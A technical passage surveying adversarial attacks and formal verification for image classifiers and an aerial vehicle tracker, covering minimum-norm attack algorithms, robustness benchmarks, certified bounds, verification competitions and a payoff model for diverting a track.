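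$$\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla f(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_2}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \epsilon\,\frac{\delta}{\|\delta\|_2}.$$

The budget $\epsilon$ shrinks by 5% if the current image fools the network and grows by 5% if it doesn't. This rule determines the length of the change, so the gradient determines only its direction.

On the ellipse, suppose the attack has already found the best direction and starts with a budget of 1. The budget grows in 5% steps until the attack first succeeds, at 1.34. It then drops 5% to 1.27, where the attack fails, rises to about 1.34 again, and so on. Each fall and rise together multiply the budget by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so each successful budget is slightly smaller than the one before. Two dozen steps after the first success, the smallest successful budget is 1.30.

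The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extended this in 2021 to L0, L1 and L-infinity. It also stores the best change found so far. According to *Adversarial Frontiers*, the budget shrinks towards the size of that change after a success and expands after a failure. The adjustments get smaller over time, so the budget settles instead of oscillating by 5% indefinitely.

L0 needs an extra trick because it is a count. Changing a pixel by 0.31 instead of 0.30 doesn't alter the number of changed pixels, so the gradient of the count is zero almost everywhere and gives an optimiser nothing to follow. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count with

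$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is a small positive number. If $\sigma$ is 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the total and a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. Large changes count almost fully and tiny ones count for little, and everything in between has a usable gradient. The attack works on fooling the network until it succeeds, switches to reducing this sum, and goes back whenever the image stops fooling the network.

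### DeepConcolic

The other tool used on the aerial tracker applies coverage criteria, which are meant to show how much of the network remains untested. Sun and colleagues argue that attack algorithms don't provide this information, so a tester can't use them to decide when to stop. The simplest criterion, neuron coverage, requires each neuron's output to exceed a threshold in at least one test. The criteria adapted from aviation software work with groups of neurons, called features. A feature in one layer depends on connected features in the layer before, much as a decision in an ordinary program depends on its conditions, and the criteria require tests that exercise those earlier features.

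Concolic testing combines concrete and symbolic execution. In concrete execution, the tool runs an image through the network and records the neurons' activations. In symbolic execution, it treats the network's calculations as constraints and solves for an input that meets a test condition no existing image has met. Repeating this produces a collection of altered images, including adversarial examples, which the network labels differently from the original.

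For a payoff, the tracker researchers need one distance per image. If $A(N, x)$ is the collection that the tool generates for network $N$ from image $x$, they take

$$\min_{\tilde{x} \in A(N,x)} \|\tilde{x} - x\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad N(\tilde{x}) \neq N(x).$$

They discard the tests that leave the label unchanged and choose the closest of the rest. The formula looks like the one for the minimal perturbation, but it takes the minimum over only the images that the tool generated. More tests can lower the result but never raise it. There is little reason to expect the result to be near the true minimum, because the test conditions concern which neurons respond, and the nearest adversarial example may not satisfy any condition that was still unmet.

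Sun and colleagues state that testing a network in this way gives no guarantee, just as testing ordinary software doesn't prove it correct. That limit is reasonable for a testing tool, but it is more of a concern when the tool's distances are used to support a claim that no attacker can succeed with a smaller change.

### How close the attacks get

Nobody knows the true minimal distance for most images and networks, so benchmarks compare each attack with the best result that any attack has found. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) ran 102 implementations of 20 or so attacks on nine image classifiers. Five classified images from CIFAR-10 and four classified images from ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Seven of the nine had some defence against attacks. Each attack got at most 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 steps of one forward and one backward pass. The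 reference for each image was the smallest distance that any attack found.

Cinà and colleagues also included attacks designed for a fixed budget. For these, the benchmark doubled or halved the budget until it had one success and one failure, then kept halving the gap between them. One such attack, auto-projected gradient descent or APGD, matched the best specialised attack in L2 on CIFAR-10:

| L2 attack on CIFAR-10 | Images fooled | Score | Queries used |
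|---|---|---|---|
| DDN | 100% | 92.9 | 1,996 |
| APGD | 100% | 92.9 | 1,530 |
| FMN | 99.5% | 90.8 | 1,996 |
| DeepFool, Foolbox version | 98.6% | 40.6 | 511 |
| DeepFool, ART version | 84.9% | 32.3 | 1,610 |

The versions of DeepFool in Foolbox and ART, two libraries of attack software, were both among the five worst L2 results. This is presumably in large part because DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary, whereas DDN and FMN use their remaining queries to look for a closer adversarial example. In L0, the attack from *σ-zero* scored 98.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 85.3 for FMN, and 99.8 on ImageNet.

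The scores are not ratios of distances. They compare areas under the curve of accuracy against budget, and some algebra turns that into something easier to interpret. Let $m$ be the average distance that an attack finds on the images the network originally classified correctly, $m^*$ the average of the best known distances, and $D$ the best known distance for the hardest image. The average $m$ counts any failure, or any distance above $D$, as $D$. The score for one network is then

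$$\frac{D - m}{D - m^*}.$$

If the hardest image needs twice the average distance, DeepFool's score of 40.6 means that its changes are on average about 59% larger than the best known ones. If the hardest image needs three times the average, they are about 119% larger. For DDN's score of 92.9, the corresponding figures are 7% and 14%. These figures are only illustrations, since the published score is an average over several networks, but they show that DeepFool's overshoot was probably far more than the 5% in the ellipse example.

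Carlini and Wagner's attack also did badly in L-infinity, scoring 62.5 on CIFAR-10 and succeeding on 86.2% of images. But Cinà and colleagues had to fit its whole search for $c$ into the 2,000 queries, so the result shows that the attack is slow and is weaker evidence of what it can find with more time.

Members of the AttackBench team developed the top L0 and L2 attacks, which is a reason for some caution, but the team released the code, and other researchers developed APGD. Nearly all of the highest-ranked attacks use the gradient's direction but ignore its size, and they shorten their steps as the search goes on.

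The software made as much difference as the choice of attack. APGD scored 90.9 in L1 on CIFAR-10 in its original code and about 26 in ART. By default, ART's version restarted the search from five random points, which used up the queries before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet in L2, the original code scored 36.2 and another library's version scored 95.9, apparently because their default loss functions differ. A payoff computed with "APGD" or "DeepFool" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers state the version and settings they used.

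*Adversarial Frontiers*, from July 2026, is the most recent step. It builds on the observation that different attacks do best on different images, so keeping the smallest distance found by several attacks beats any single attack. It uses seven minimum-norm attacks, including a new version of APGD that adjusts its own budget, but not DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack. A selection procedure repeatedly gives more queries to whichever attack improves the result most per extra query, up to a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 per image.

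The researchers used 17 defended classifiers to choose the combinations and 13 others to test them, with 1,000 images for each. At 12,000 queries, the average score on the 13 test classifiers was 99.6 in L2 and L-infinity and 98.9 in L1. DDN had tied for first place in the CIFAR-10 table two years earlier, but it received no queries in any of the chosen L2 combinations because other attacks in the pool added more for the same number of queries.

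On one ImageNet classifier with an L2 budget of 3, AutoAttack, the standard fixed-budget test, left 20.3% of the images correctly classified, while the 12,000-query combination left 15.5%. AutoAttack had therefore missed a change within the budget for about one image in 20. In L-infinity, the results were nearly the same, with AutoAttack very slightly ahead on average.

A score near 100 means only that a combination comes close to the best that this pool of attacks can do. It doesn't show whether they all miss the same nearby change. All seven attacks follow gradients, and *Adversarial Frontiers* acknowledges that they don't give a faithful result for defences that hide or distort the gradient. The same limit applies to its shortcut for comparing two defences. If a new defence already looks weaker after 4,000 queries than an old one does after 12,000, the paper recommends rejecting the new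 one, since more queries can only make it look worse. This is a sensible way to save time, but a stronger attack could lower the old defence's distances too.

None of these classifiers resembles the tracker's first network. DeepFool's overshoot on that network is unknown, and it may well be smaller than on heavily defended photograph classifiers. One could find out with little effort by running several newer attacks on each window and keeping the smallest distance found by any of them or by DeepFool. This could lower the recorded payoffs but not raise them.

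## Proving that no smaller change exists

If an attack fools a network with a change of size 1.5, the minimal perturbation is at most 1.5. Showing that it is also at least 0.9 requires a proof that every image within 0.9 of the original keeps its label. A distance proved this way is a certified lower bound. *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks* (2024) judges verification methods by the size of this bound, since a better method certifies a distance closer to the true minimum. DeepFool and DeepConcolic supply only an upper bound for the aerial tracker.

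Most verifiers try to prove that $f$, the vehicle score minus the non-vehicle score, stays positive for every change within a fixed budget. Repeating this with larger and smaller budgets gives a distance.

### Interval propagation

A network with two inputs is enough to show how such a proof works and where it loses precision:

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

ReLU, a common operation in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. At the point (2, 1), the sum $x_1 + x_2$ is 3, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ is 1, and $f$ is 2. An adversary who lowers $x_2$ to 0 makes the sum and the difference both equal to 2, which brings $f$ to zero. This change has an L-infinity size of 1, and no smaller change works.

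Interval propagation replaces every number in the calculation with a range. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as the fastest and simplest way to bound a network's output. With a budget of $\epsilon$, $x_1$ lies between $2 - \epsilon$ and $2 + \epsilon$, and $x_2$ between $1 - \epsilon$ and $1 + \epsilon$. The sum is therefore at least $3 - 2\epsilon$ and the difference at most $1 + 2\epsilon$, so for small budgets

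$$f \ge (3 - 2\epsilon) - (1 + 2\epsilon) = 2 - 4\epsilon.$$

This is positive as long as $\epsilon$ is below 0.5, so the method certifies a distance of 0.5, half the true minimum.

The slack comes from treating the sum and the difference as independent. At a budget of 0.5, the sum is lowest when $x_1$ is 1.5, but the difference is highest when $x_1$ is 2.5, so no single input does both. The lowest value $f$ takes within the budget is 1, but the calculation gives a lower bound of 0. In a deep network the same error can arise at every layer, and the ranges may become too wide to prove anything.

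### Linear relaxations and branch and bound

A more careful method keeps track of how each quantity depends on the inputs. Up to a budget of 0.5, the difference cannot become negative, so ReLU leaves it alone and $f$ is simply $2x_2$. Beyond 0.5 the difference can have either sign, and ReLU bends at zero. A linear relaxation replaces the bend with a straight line that lies on or above it. If the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges from a negative $l$ to a positive $u$, then

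$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

In the example, $l = 1 - 2\epsilon$ and $u = 1 + 2\epsilon$. Replacing the second ReLU with the line gives $f \ge 2.5 - 3\epsilon$, which certifies a distance of 0.83. The remaining slack comes from the gap between the line and the ReLU's bend.

Splitting the problem into two cases removes it. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, then $f = 2x_2$, which is at least $2 - 2\epsilon$. If $x_1$ is less than $x_2$, the second ReLU outputs zero and $f = x_1 + x_2$, which is at least $3 - 2\epsilon$. Both bounds are positive for every budget $\epsilon$ below 1. The attack succeeds at exactly 1, so that is the smallest change that works.

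Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The algorithm first computes a relaxed bound and splits only if that bound is inconclusive. At a budget of 0.9, the relaxation gives an inconclusive bound of −0.2. After one split the bounds are 0.2 and 1.2, and the proof is complete because both are positive. If one were still negative, the algorithm would split that case again on another ReLU. A network with $n$ ReLUs that can be either active or inactive within the budget has up to $2^n$ cases, but a good relaxation settles most of them in large groups.

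A verifier can fail to reach an answer because its relaxation is too loose, its attack is too weak, or both. *E-Globe* (2026) found that three fast relaxation methods gave very loose bounds on the lowest score for ten images of handwritten digits from MNIST, at an L-infinity budget of 0.1. It also found that, on small colour photographs, a common gradient attack often left a wide gap above the lowest score.

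### Exact solvers

A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches the right answer. Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks when it can split on every ReLU. Other complete verifiers pass the whole problem to a general-purpose solver.

Reluplex (2017) is a satisfiability solver, a program that finds values meeting a list of conditions or proves that none exist. It takes the network's equations, a limit on the size of the change, and the condition that the label must differ. If no values meet all of these conditions, no adversarial example exists within that limit.

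A mixed-integer program can look for the smallest distance directly. For each ReLU with input $z$ and output $y$, it introduces a switch $a$ that has to be 0 or 1, with the constraints

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le ua, \quad y \le z - l(1 - a).$$

Setting $a$ to 1 forces $y = z$, and setting it to 0 forces $y = 0$. The solver minimises the size of the change subject to $f \le 0$. Letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1 turns the constraints back into the linear relaxation, which such solvers use to compute bounds as they run. A solver that runs out of time can still report the best lower and upper bounds it has found.

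### The hardness result

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given L-infinity budget is NP-complete, and extended the result to other norms. The paper built on earlier work on more general properties of ReLU networks by Guy Katz and colleagues, who developed Reluplex.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each 0 or 1, and a puzzle requires "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$". Only $a = 0$, $b = 0$, $c = 1$ breaks this rule, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1 in that case and 0 in every other. A network with one such unit per rule can count the broken rules and change its label when the count is zero. Finding an adversarial example for this network means solving the puzzle, and no known method solves all such puzzles quickly.

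Unless P equals NP, which few computer scientists expect, no algorithm can determine for every network and image whether a smaller adversarial change exists in time that grows only polynomially with their size. One pass through the network is enough to check a proposed change, but a proof that no such change exists may have to cover exponentially many cases.

But the result concerns the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi say they chose their networks without considering how likely they are to occur in practice. Verifiers can handle even networks built from logic puzzles when the networks are small. In a 2026 competition between verifiers, four tools solved all 100 puzzles of this type, with up to 100 variables each, within the time limit.

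### How close attacks come to the proven minimum

The benchmarks in the previous section compared each attack with the best result from any attack, which can change when a better attack is found. On small networks, an exact solver can find the true minimum to use instead.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) made the first substantial comparison between the distances an attack finds and the smallest distances possible. They trained a digit classifier with 20,000 weights and three layers of 24 hidden neurons, and took ten images with nine wrong target labels each. For each of the 90 cases, they used Carlini and Wagner's attack to find a starting distance, then used Reluplex to search below it, halving the range until the distance proved safe and the distance at which an attack was known differed by less than 0.001.

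In L-infinity, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 cases. The average distance was 0.042 for the attack and 0.038 for the proven minimum, and the improvement averaged 11.6%. In many cases, however, the true minimum was 30% or 40% below the attack's result. The gradient had initially led away from the closest adversarial example, and the attack had settled in a local minimum. Taking random steps before the search did not help much.

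Carlini and colleagues also repeated the test on a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples. Across the 35 cases that Reluplex finished for both versions, this training raised the average proven minimum from 0.039 to 0.165. An attack can't establish this gain, because the training might only have made the attack less effective. The training also made the proofs easier, so Reluplex finished 81 of 90 cases instead of 38.

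Marro and Lombardi used a far larger sample of 2,241 digits and 2,269 photographs from CIFAR-10, on 18 trained networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 parameters. For each image, they kept the smallest L-infinity distance found by any of six attacks, including DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's, or by random noise. A mixed-integer solver then computed the true minimum. The attacks' average distance was 4.1% too large for the digits and 2.2% too large for the photographs. The experiment took about 45,000 processor-core hours, mostly for the solver.

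The overshoot was so regular that a straight-line fit predicted the true distance almost perfectly from the distance the attacks found. Marro and Lombardi conclude that several good attacks together can replace a verifier where no formal guarantee is necessary. That is fair for networks like theirs, but easy cases are overrepresented in the evidence. They left out the images that the solver could not finish, 12% of the digits and 16% of the photographs, and their photograph classifiers were right on only 32% to 56% of unaltered images. A correction of 2% or 4% also does not protect against the occasional image on which every attack overestimates the distance by 30%.

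### Bounds from the steepest slope

If $f$ can change by at most $L$ (a Lipschitz constant) per unit of distance, then no input change smaller than $f(x)/L$ can bring it to zero. In the two-input example, $f$ never changes by more than 2 per unit of L-infinity distance, so the bound is 2/2 = 1, which is exact. For a large network, computing the steepest slope exactly is very hard. It is easier to multiply the largest possible amplifications of the layers and use the product as $L$. In the example, each of the two layers can double a change, so the product is 4 and the certified distance falls to 0.5.

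CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for Network Robustness), which researchers at the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab presented in 2018, estimates the slope by sampling. It computes gradients at many random points around the image, takes the largest from each batch, and fits a distribution from extreme value theory to those maxima, much as a hydrologist might estimate the worst possible flood from yearly records. It then uses the estimated upper limit of that distribution in place of $L$.

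A CLEVER score estimates the distance to the nearest label change from sampled slopes, so it can exceed the true distance and isn't a proven lower bound. Suppose a classifier's margin is 1 at the original input, and the label changes when the margin reaches 0. Within one unit of the input on either side, the margin falls with a slope of 2, except in a strip 0.002 wide, 0.1 units away, where the slope is 1,000. The label changes inside the strip, at a distance of about 0.1. Five hundred random points from this two-unit interval miss the strip 61% of the time. Every sampled slope is then 2, and the estimated distance is 0.5, five times the true one. In 1,764 dimensions, a region like this can be much harder to hit. A defence that flattens the gradient at most points would also raise the CLEVER score without moving the decision boundary.

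### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gets a real guarantee from sampling by changing the classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the input, runs the network on many noisy copies, and returns the most common label. With two labels, if the winning label has probability $p$ under the noise, then no change with an L2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

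can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, this gives 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible boundary for a given $p$, which is flat. If a flat boundary lies at distance $d$ from the image, the label stays the same under the noise with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$. Setting this equal to $p$ and solving for $d$ gives $R$. An adversary must move the image a distance $R$ straight towards this boundary to tie the vote, and any other boundary with the same $p$ requires at least as large a change.

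No one can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the software estimates a lower limit from the votes, and the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "vehicle", $p$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius for $\sigma = 0.5$ is 1.23. A radius of 1.91 requires 100,000 copies, all with the same label.

Smoothing works with a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. But its guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network could still have an adversarial example at a distance of 0.01, since it may mislabel 1% of the noisy copies, and one of those errors could be very close to the image. Interval propagation, linear relaxations, exact solvers and true Lipschitz bounds all apply to the original network. A smoothing certificate would be relevant to the aerial tracker only if the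 tracker used the smoothed classifier, which would require thousands of passes for every candidate vehicle.

The certified radius also cannot be very large for such small vehicles. Painting over a typical car in the current frame changes the image by about 1.5 in L2. If a classifier labels both the car and the bare road correctly, the certified radii around the two windows cannot add up to more than 1.5 under any certification method, because otherwise some image in between would have two labels. A certified radius of 1.16 for the car therefore leaves at most 0.34 for the road.

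### The 2026 verification competition

Developers of verifiers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports the July 2026 results for 13 tools. Each problem consists of a network, a set of permitted inputs and a property to prove or refute within a time limit. Tools earn 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

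The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs branch and bound over linear relaxations on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with an AI coding tool in two months, came second with 3,108. Many of the problems have only a handful of inputs, though, and the results on images vary far more. These are α,β-CROWN's:

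| Task | Parameters | Budget | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, networks trained for certification | not stated | 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | not stated | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15, apparently grey levels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
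| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | e.g. 0.01 mm of movement | 93 | 6 | 1 |

The budgets are measured in L-infinity, except for camera movement. The shares do not describe typical images. When the α,β-CROWN team proposed the vision-transformer and CIFAR-100 problems, for example, it left out images that a simpler method could already verify. Results for the networks trained for certification are more representative, because each network's developers ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. One CIFAR-10 network labelled 83.5% of unaltered images correctly. The verifier proved that 66.0% of all images kept their correct label at a budget of 2/255, and it timed out on another 6.6%, so the true figure is between 66.0% and 72.6%. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) recommends reporting this kind of interval, using proofs for the lower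 end and attacks for the upper end. At 8/255, a network of the same design had a narrower interval, from 35.5% to 36.8%, but it labelled only 57.2% of unaltered images correctly.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a photograph classifier with 138 million parameters, where the permitted changes ranged from a single pixel to the whole image, but it could not prove any property of the much smaller traffic-sign networks.

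L0 needs its own methods because the adversary can choose which values to change. There are about 140 trillion ways to choose five of the 1,764 values in the tracker's window. *FocusBranch* (2026) groups these choices and splits the groups only where necessary. It verified 88% of cases (2,799 of 3,189) with limits of three to six changed pixels, including 99.8% of those at three pixels and 86.6% of those at five. The time limit was usually half an hour.

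Verifiers can also have bugs. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN for one. On the vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 images, while no other tool reported proofs for more than 123. The rules count a reported proof as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample, and the α,β-CROWN team had already removed the images for which it could find one. ACT may be much better at verifying these networks, or it may have a bug that the test could not reveal. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check. A proof may also fail to hold when the network runs on a computer, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic and the computer rounds its results.

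### Detectors and position estimates

A detector is harder to verify than a classifier because it returns many boxes, each with a position and a confidence score. *ROSAR* (2024), a paper on finding objects in sonar images, judged formal verification of full-sized detectors such as YOLOX infeasible in most cases and used attacks instead.

The 2026 competition included a version of the YOLOv2 detector with a much smaller network at its core. Tools had to prove that at least one box would still report the same object with enough confidence, which an adversary trying to hide a vehicle must prevent. α,β-CROWN proved this in 66 of 72 cases (92%), and no tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not state the budget, so the figure doesn't show how large an attack the detector can withstand. A separate benchmark used a traffic-sign detector with about 100,000 parameters and let only two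 input numbers vary. Four tools settled all 39 cases, with 11 proofs and 28 counterexamples.

Some work on estimating positions from images reduces the size of the verification problem. For example, one competition benchmark checks a network that estimates the distance to a vehicle ahead. A second network generates the camera image from five numbers, so the verifier has to cover five dimensions instead of thousands of pixels. α,β-CROWN proved 8 of the benchmark's 21 properties and refuted 12, on networks with 0.5 to 68 million parameters. The proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which excludes most of what an adversary with access to the pixels could do.

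*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) covers systems that find marked points on an object and compute the object's position and orientation from them. The paper calculates how far each point may shift before the error in the final estimate becomes too large, then verifies that the network stays within those limits. To make verification possible, it replaces some of the network's operations with simpler ones, so the proof applies to the modified network. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) verifies all the points jointly instead of giving each a separate limit.

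The aerial tracker's networks may be small enough for these tools. The first takes 1,764 values and has two labels, while the CIFAR-100 classifiers in the competition take 3,072 values and have 100 labels. The second takes 8,100 values and returns a 15 by 15 map, similar to the cut-down YOLOv2, which takes 8,112 values and returns a 13 by 13 grid. However, that detector had been trained on adversarial examples, which made proofs easier in Carlini and colleagues' experiment. An ordinary network might yield only small certified distances. Even so, a certified distance for each window would give the recorded payoff a lower bound as well as an upper bound.

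## Payoff as the cost of diverting a whole track

Diverting a track can take more than one altered image. The adversary may have to hide several vehicles in one frame, or one vehicle in several frames. Each altered image has its own payoff, the norm-distance by which the adversary changes it to make the network classify it as empty. *Formal Verification of Robustness and Resilience of Learning-Enabled State Estimation Systems* adds up these payoffs and searches for the attack with the smallest total among those that take the track far enough off course.

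### Payoffs in game theory

Players in game theory want large payoffs, whereas the adversary in the tracking model wants a small one.

Earlier work on fooling classifiers treated gains and costs separately. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues described a game between a spammer and the designer of a spam filter. The spammer's payoff is the gain from getting a message through minus the cost of the changes that disguise it, so the spammer leaves the message unchanged if the cost would exceed the gain. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek dropped the gain and asked how an attacker who can only query a classifier could find the lowest-cost input that gets past it. Their "adversarial cost" is the closest counterpart to the tracker's payoff.

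A distance can also be the payoff of a game, as in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020) by Min Wu, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues. One player picks a feature of the image and the other picks how to alter its pixels. The second player always tries to minimize the distance to an adversarial example. The result is the size of the minimal perturbation if the first player helps, or a measure of how robust individual features are if the first player resists.

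Cost-sensitive attacks aim to do the most damage possible while keeping the norm of the change within a set limit. In *Adversarial Examples for Cost-Sensitive Classifiers*, Hartnett, Lohn and Sedlack (2019) gave each kind of mistake its own cost to the defender and treated the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into 900 ordinary and 100 sensitive ones. Mistaking a sensitive object for an ordinary one had a cost of 200, the reverse mistake had a cost of 5, and mistakes within a group had a cost of 1 or 2. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16 grey levels. An attack that targeted random wrong labels cut one classifier's accuracy from 68.3% to 57.0% and raised its average cost from 6.47 to 8.44. An attack that aimed to maximize the expected cost reduced accuracy less, to 60.1%,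 but raised the average cost to 13.94.

The tracking model swaps these roles. It minimises the norm, and the adversary's gain, the deviation of the track, enters only as a constraint. If the threshold is 100 pixels, attacks that cause 101 and 5,000 pixels of deviation count equally as successes. The adversary also has no opponent, because the tracker follows fixed rules. Unlike a game with gains and costs, this formulation does not require specifying how much image change a pixel of deviation is worth.

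### The tracker as a transition system

To search through possible attacks, the researchers model the tracker as a transition system, a set of states with arrows between them. They call their version a {PO}²-LTS, for "payoff and partially-ordered label transition system". A state is the Kalman filter's estimate together with its uncertainty, $(s_k, P_k)$. Each state has one arrow for every candidate detection in the next frame, and the arrow leads to the state that the filter's equations give for that detection.

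Each arrow is labeled with the payoff of its own detection, which is the amount of change the adversary must make to hide that detection and so close the arrow. Following the arrow can require a very different amount of change.

An order among the arrows supplies the rest. One arrow comes before another if the adversary has to hide the first detection to make the tracker take the second. For the aerial tracking system, which takes the detection nearest to the predicted location, this is simply the order of distance. The combined payoff of a step from $\tilde\rho_{k-1}$ to $\tilde\rho_k$ is then

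$$\varphi(\tilde\rho_{k-1}, \tilde\rho_k) = \sum_{(\tilde\rho_{k-1},\, \rho') \,\prec\, (\tilde\rho_{k-1},\, \tilde\rho_k)} \pi(\tilde\rho_{k-1}, \rho'),$$

where $\pi$ is the payoff on an arrow and the sum covers every arrow that comes before the one the adversary wants. (The longer paper describes the order as reflexive, so that each arrow would come before itself. The sum only makes sense without that, since otherwise the adversary would pay to hide the very detection the tracker is supposed to take.)

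Suppose the gate contains three detections. A is the nearest to the predicted location and belongs to the tracked car, B is the next nearest, and C is the farthest. Hiding A, B and C requires changes with L2 norms of 3, 4 and 5, respectively.

| What the tracker takes | What the adversary hides | Sum of payoffs | Joint L2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | nothing | 0 | 0 |
| B | A | 3 | 3 |
| C | A and B | 7 | 5 |
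| no detection | A, B and C | 12 | 7.07 |

Forcing the tracker onto C costs 7. C's own payoff doesn't count toward this, because C has to stay visible. It counts only if the adversary wants to leave the tracker with nothing to follow, which costs 12. The formal definition has no arrow for this case, but the search algorithm includes it.

The first choice affects how large a change the adversary needs later. If the tracker takes C, its next prediction starts from a different position and velocity, so other vehicles may fall inside the gate and in a different order. If it takes nothing, the gate widens, which gives the adversary more cars to steer the track towards and possibly more to hide. Often the adversary needs to make a change only once, because after the track has settled on another car, that car's next detection is usually the nearest one to the new prediction, and the tracker follows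 it without further changes.

### Adding the payoffs

The last column of the table combines the changes to the separate windows into one list and takes its L2 norm. For A and B this gives $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ instead of 7. If the payoffs were L1 distances, the joint norm would equal their sum. If they were L-infinity distances, it would equal the largest single payoff. Adding the payoffs is therefore a choice, and for L2 it gives a larger total for attacks on several vehicles than a joint norm does.

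Sun and colleagues had instead limited a single norm of the change to the whole image sequence, so their limit isn't comparable with a sum of payoffs, even when both use L2.

The choice between the sum and the joint L2 norm can change which attack counts as smallest. Suppose the adversary can also divert the track in a later frame by hiding a single detection, D, with a payoff of 6. D is a better target than A and B together under the sum (6 against 7), but A and B are the better target under the joint L2 norm (5 against 6). The sum suits an adversary whose effort adds up over the altered windows, whereas the joint norm suits one who faces a limit on the total change to the video. The search could handle the joint L2 norm just as easily, by adding the squares of the payoffs along a track and taking the square root at the end.

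Both columns assume that the windows don't overlap, but they often do. The first network's window is 21 pixels wide and the settled gate has a radius of only about 17 pixels, so the windows of two detections inside the gate can easily share pixels. The adversary may then be able to hide both cars with some of the same changes, which the sum counts twice. Or the changes that hide A may also hide C, which the adversary wanted to keep.

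### Robustness and resilience of a track

The adversary can alter images only between two chosen time steps, $l$ and $u$. Adding the combined payoffs of the steps in between gives the cost of the whole attack, $\varphi_{l,u}(\tilde\rho)$. The robustness problem is to find

$$\min_{\tilde\rho} \; \varphi_{l,u}(\tilde\rho) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{k=0}^{e} \|s_k - \tilde s_k\|_2 > \epsilon_{\text{rob}},$$

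where $s_k$ and $\tilde s_k$ are the filter's estimates on the original and the attacked track, and $e$ is the last step. The deviation adds up over the entire track, including the frames after the attack has stopped. A robust track is one for which this minimum is high.

Resilience is about recovery:

$$\min_{\tilde\rho} \; \max_{l \le t \le u} \|s_t - \tilde s_t\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|s_e - \tilde s_e\|_2 > \epsilon_{\text{res}}.$$

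The objective is to find the attacked track with the smallest peak deviation among those still off course at the end. The formula measures the peak only during the attack. The published results evidently measure it over the whole track, because several of the listed peaks equal the deviation at the final step, long after the attack ends. If a track jumps to a car in the next lane and the two cars later separate, its peak would be small during the attack but could be hundreds of pixels over the whole track.

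The two problems can have different tracks as solutions. To illustrate this with invented figures for the running example, suppose the tolerance is 100 for the accumulated deviation and 5 for the deviation at the end.

| Detections hidden | Combined payoff | Accumulated deviation | Peak deviation | Deviation at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 40 | 18 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 130 | 35 | 1 |
| A and B | 7 | 600 | 60 | 60 |
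| A, B and C | 12 | 450 | 45 | 45 |

The robustness of this track is 6, the smallest payoff of any attack with an accumulated deviation above 100. The harm from that attack is temporary because the track returns to the right car. The resilience is 45, from the attack with a payoff of 12. An adversary who wants to divert the track permanently would choose the attack with a payoff of 7, which has a higher peak. That attack does not affect the resilience because the resilience problem does not include payoff. A resilience figure therefore measures how the filter responds to errors of different sizes, but not the payoff needed to cause them.

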